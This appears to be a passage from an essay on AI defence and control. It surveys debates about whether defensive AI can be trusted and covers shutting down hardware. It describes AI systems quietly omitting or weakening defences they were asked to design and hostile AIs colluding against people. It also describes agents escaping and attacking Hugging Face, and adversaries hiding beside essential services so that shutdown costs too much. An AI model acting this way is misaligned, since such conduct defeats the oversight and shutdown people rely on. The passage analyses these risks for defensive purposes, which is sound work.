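The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They also think that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that familiar measures such as audits and limited permissions can keep AI systems under control. Microsoft's rapid repairs fit this view better than the backlog from Project Glasswing does.

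Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, answered Buterin in an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where it is possible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour. His main objection was that in *AI 2027* the most capable AI systems all belong to the adversary. The company and the government trust these systems and would ask them to design the defences.

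Abram Demski, another participant, added that such systems could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson thought this might expose them. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI's list lacked an important idea, that would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about whether the omission meant anything, much as they now disagree about the conduct of AI companies. He accepted that it would be different if the whole company already distrusted its AI.

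Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far a trustworthy AI could lag behind without losing. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be enough for it to lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little if both an attack and the defences needed years of construction. His argument is weaker for software, because an exploit needs no construction and models six months apart can differ greatly in hacking skill.

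Rival AI systems might check one another, but Karnofsky supposed that they would co-operate against people. In the discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several hostile superintelligences would have good reason to work together and divide the gains. Another participant suggested that one of them might instead strike a deal with humanity, but a third doubted that people could enforce it.

These objections apply much less to a criminal who uses AI. The defenders' copies of the same model have no reason to help the criminal, though they may miss whatever the attacker's copies miss. The objections are stronger when the adversary is a model with its own goals, because if those goals came from its training, the defenders' copies would probably share them. Defenders could use a model from another developer, or keep an older and weaker one to check the newer one. But Demski noted that even rival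 companies train their systems with similar methods and data, so another developer's model may be less independent than it seems.

Slow repairs are a problem whether or not the defenders' AI is on their side. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had yet built an AI that could talk users out of delusions brought on by chatbots. His example shows that people can have the means to build a defence and still not build it in time, though one example does not show that defences always arrive late.

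### Switching off the hardware

Every copy of a model needs a computer to run on, and whoever controls that computer can shut it down. Unlike most defences, shutting it down does not require understanding the adversary's plans, and it works regardless of how fast the copies think.

Defenders have to know which system to switch off. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, but did not know they were responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

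An AI adversary working for a criminal may run on a commercial service, whose provider can close the account. If the criminal has downloaded the weights, no provider can do this, and defenders have to find the hardware. Suppose copies run at ten sites and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each site. They would find all ten only 35% of the time, and the copies at a site they missed could start again elsewhere. Finding nine of the ten would still set the adversary back a long way. The search is easier if the model needs data-centre chips.

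The hardware an adversary might be using usually serves other customers too. Suppose that closing a data centre for a day would cost those customers €50 million, but would prevent €500 million of damage if an adversary were running there. Under the rule for isolating a suspect server, closing it makes sense only if the chance that an adversary is there is above 10%. An adversary could exploit this by running alongside essential services. Operators can lower the cost of a closure by preparing for one, for example by keeping AI systems on separate machines and practising how to move other customers' work.

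Defenders may also leave the hardware on because nothing looks wrong, as with the rented servers in Karnofsky's scenario. In the *AI 2027* ending where AI takes over, the company keeps Agent-4 running despite its safety team's warnings, partly because it fears losing its lead to a Chinese rival.
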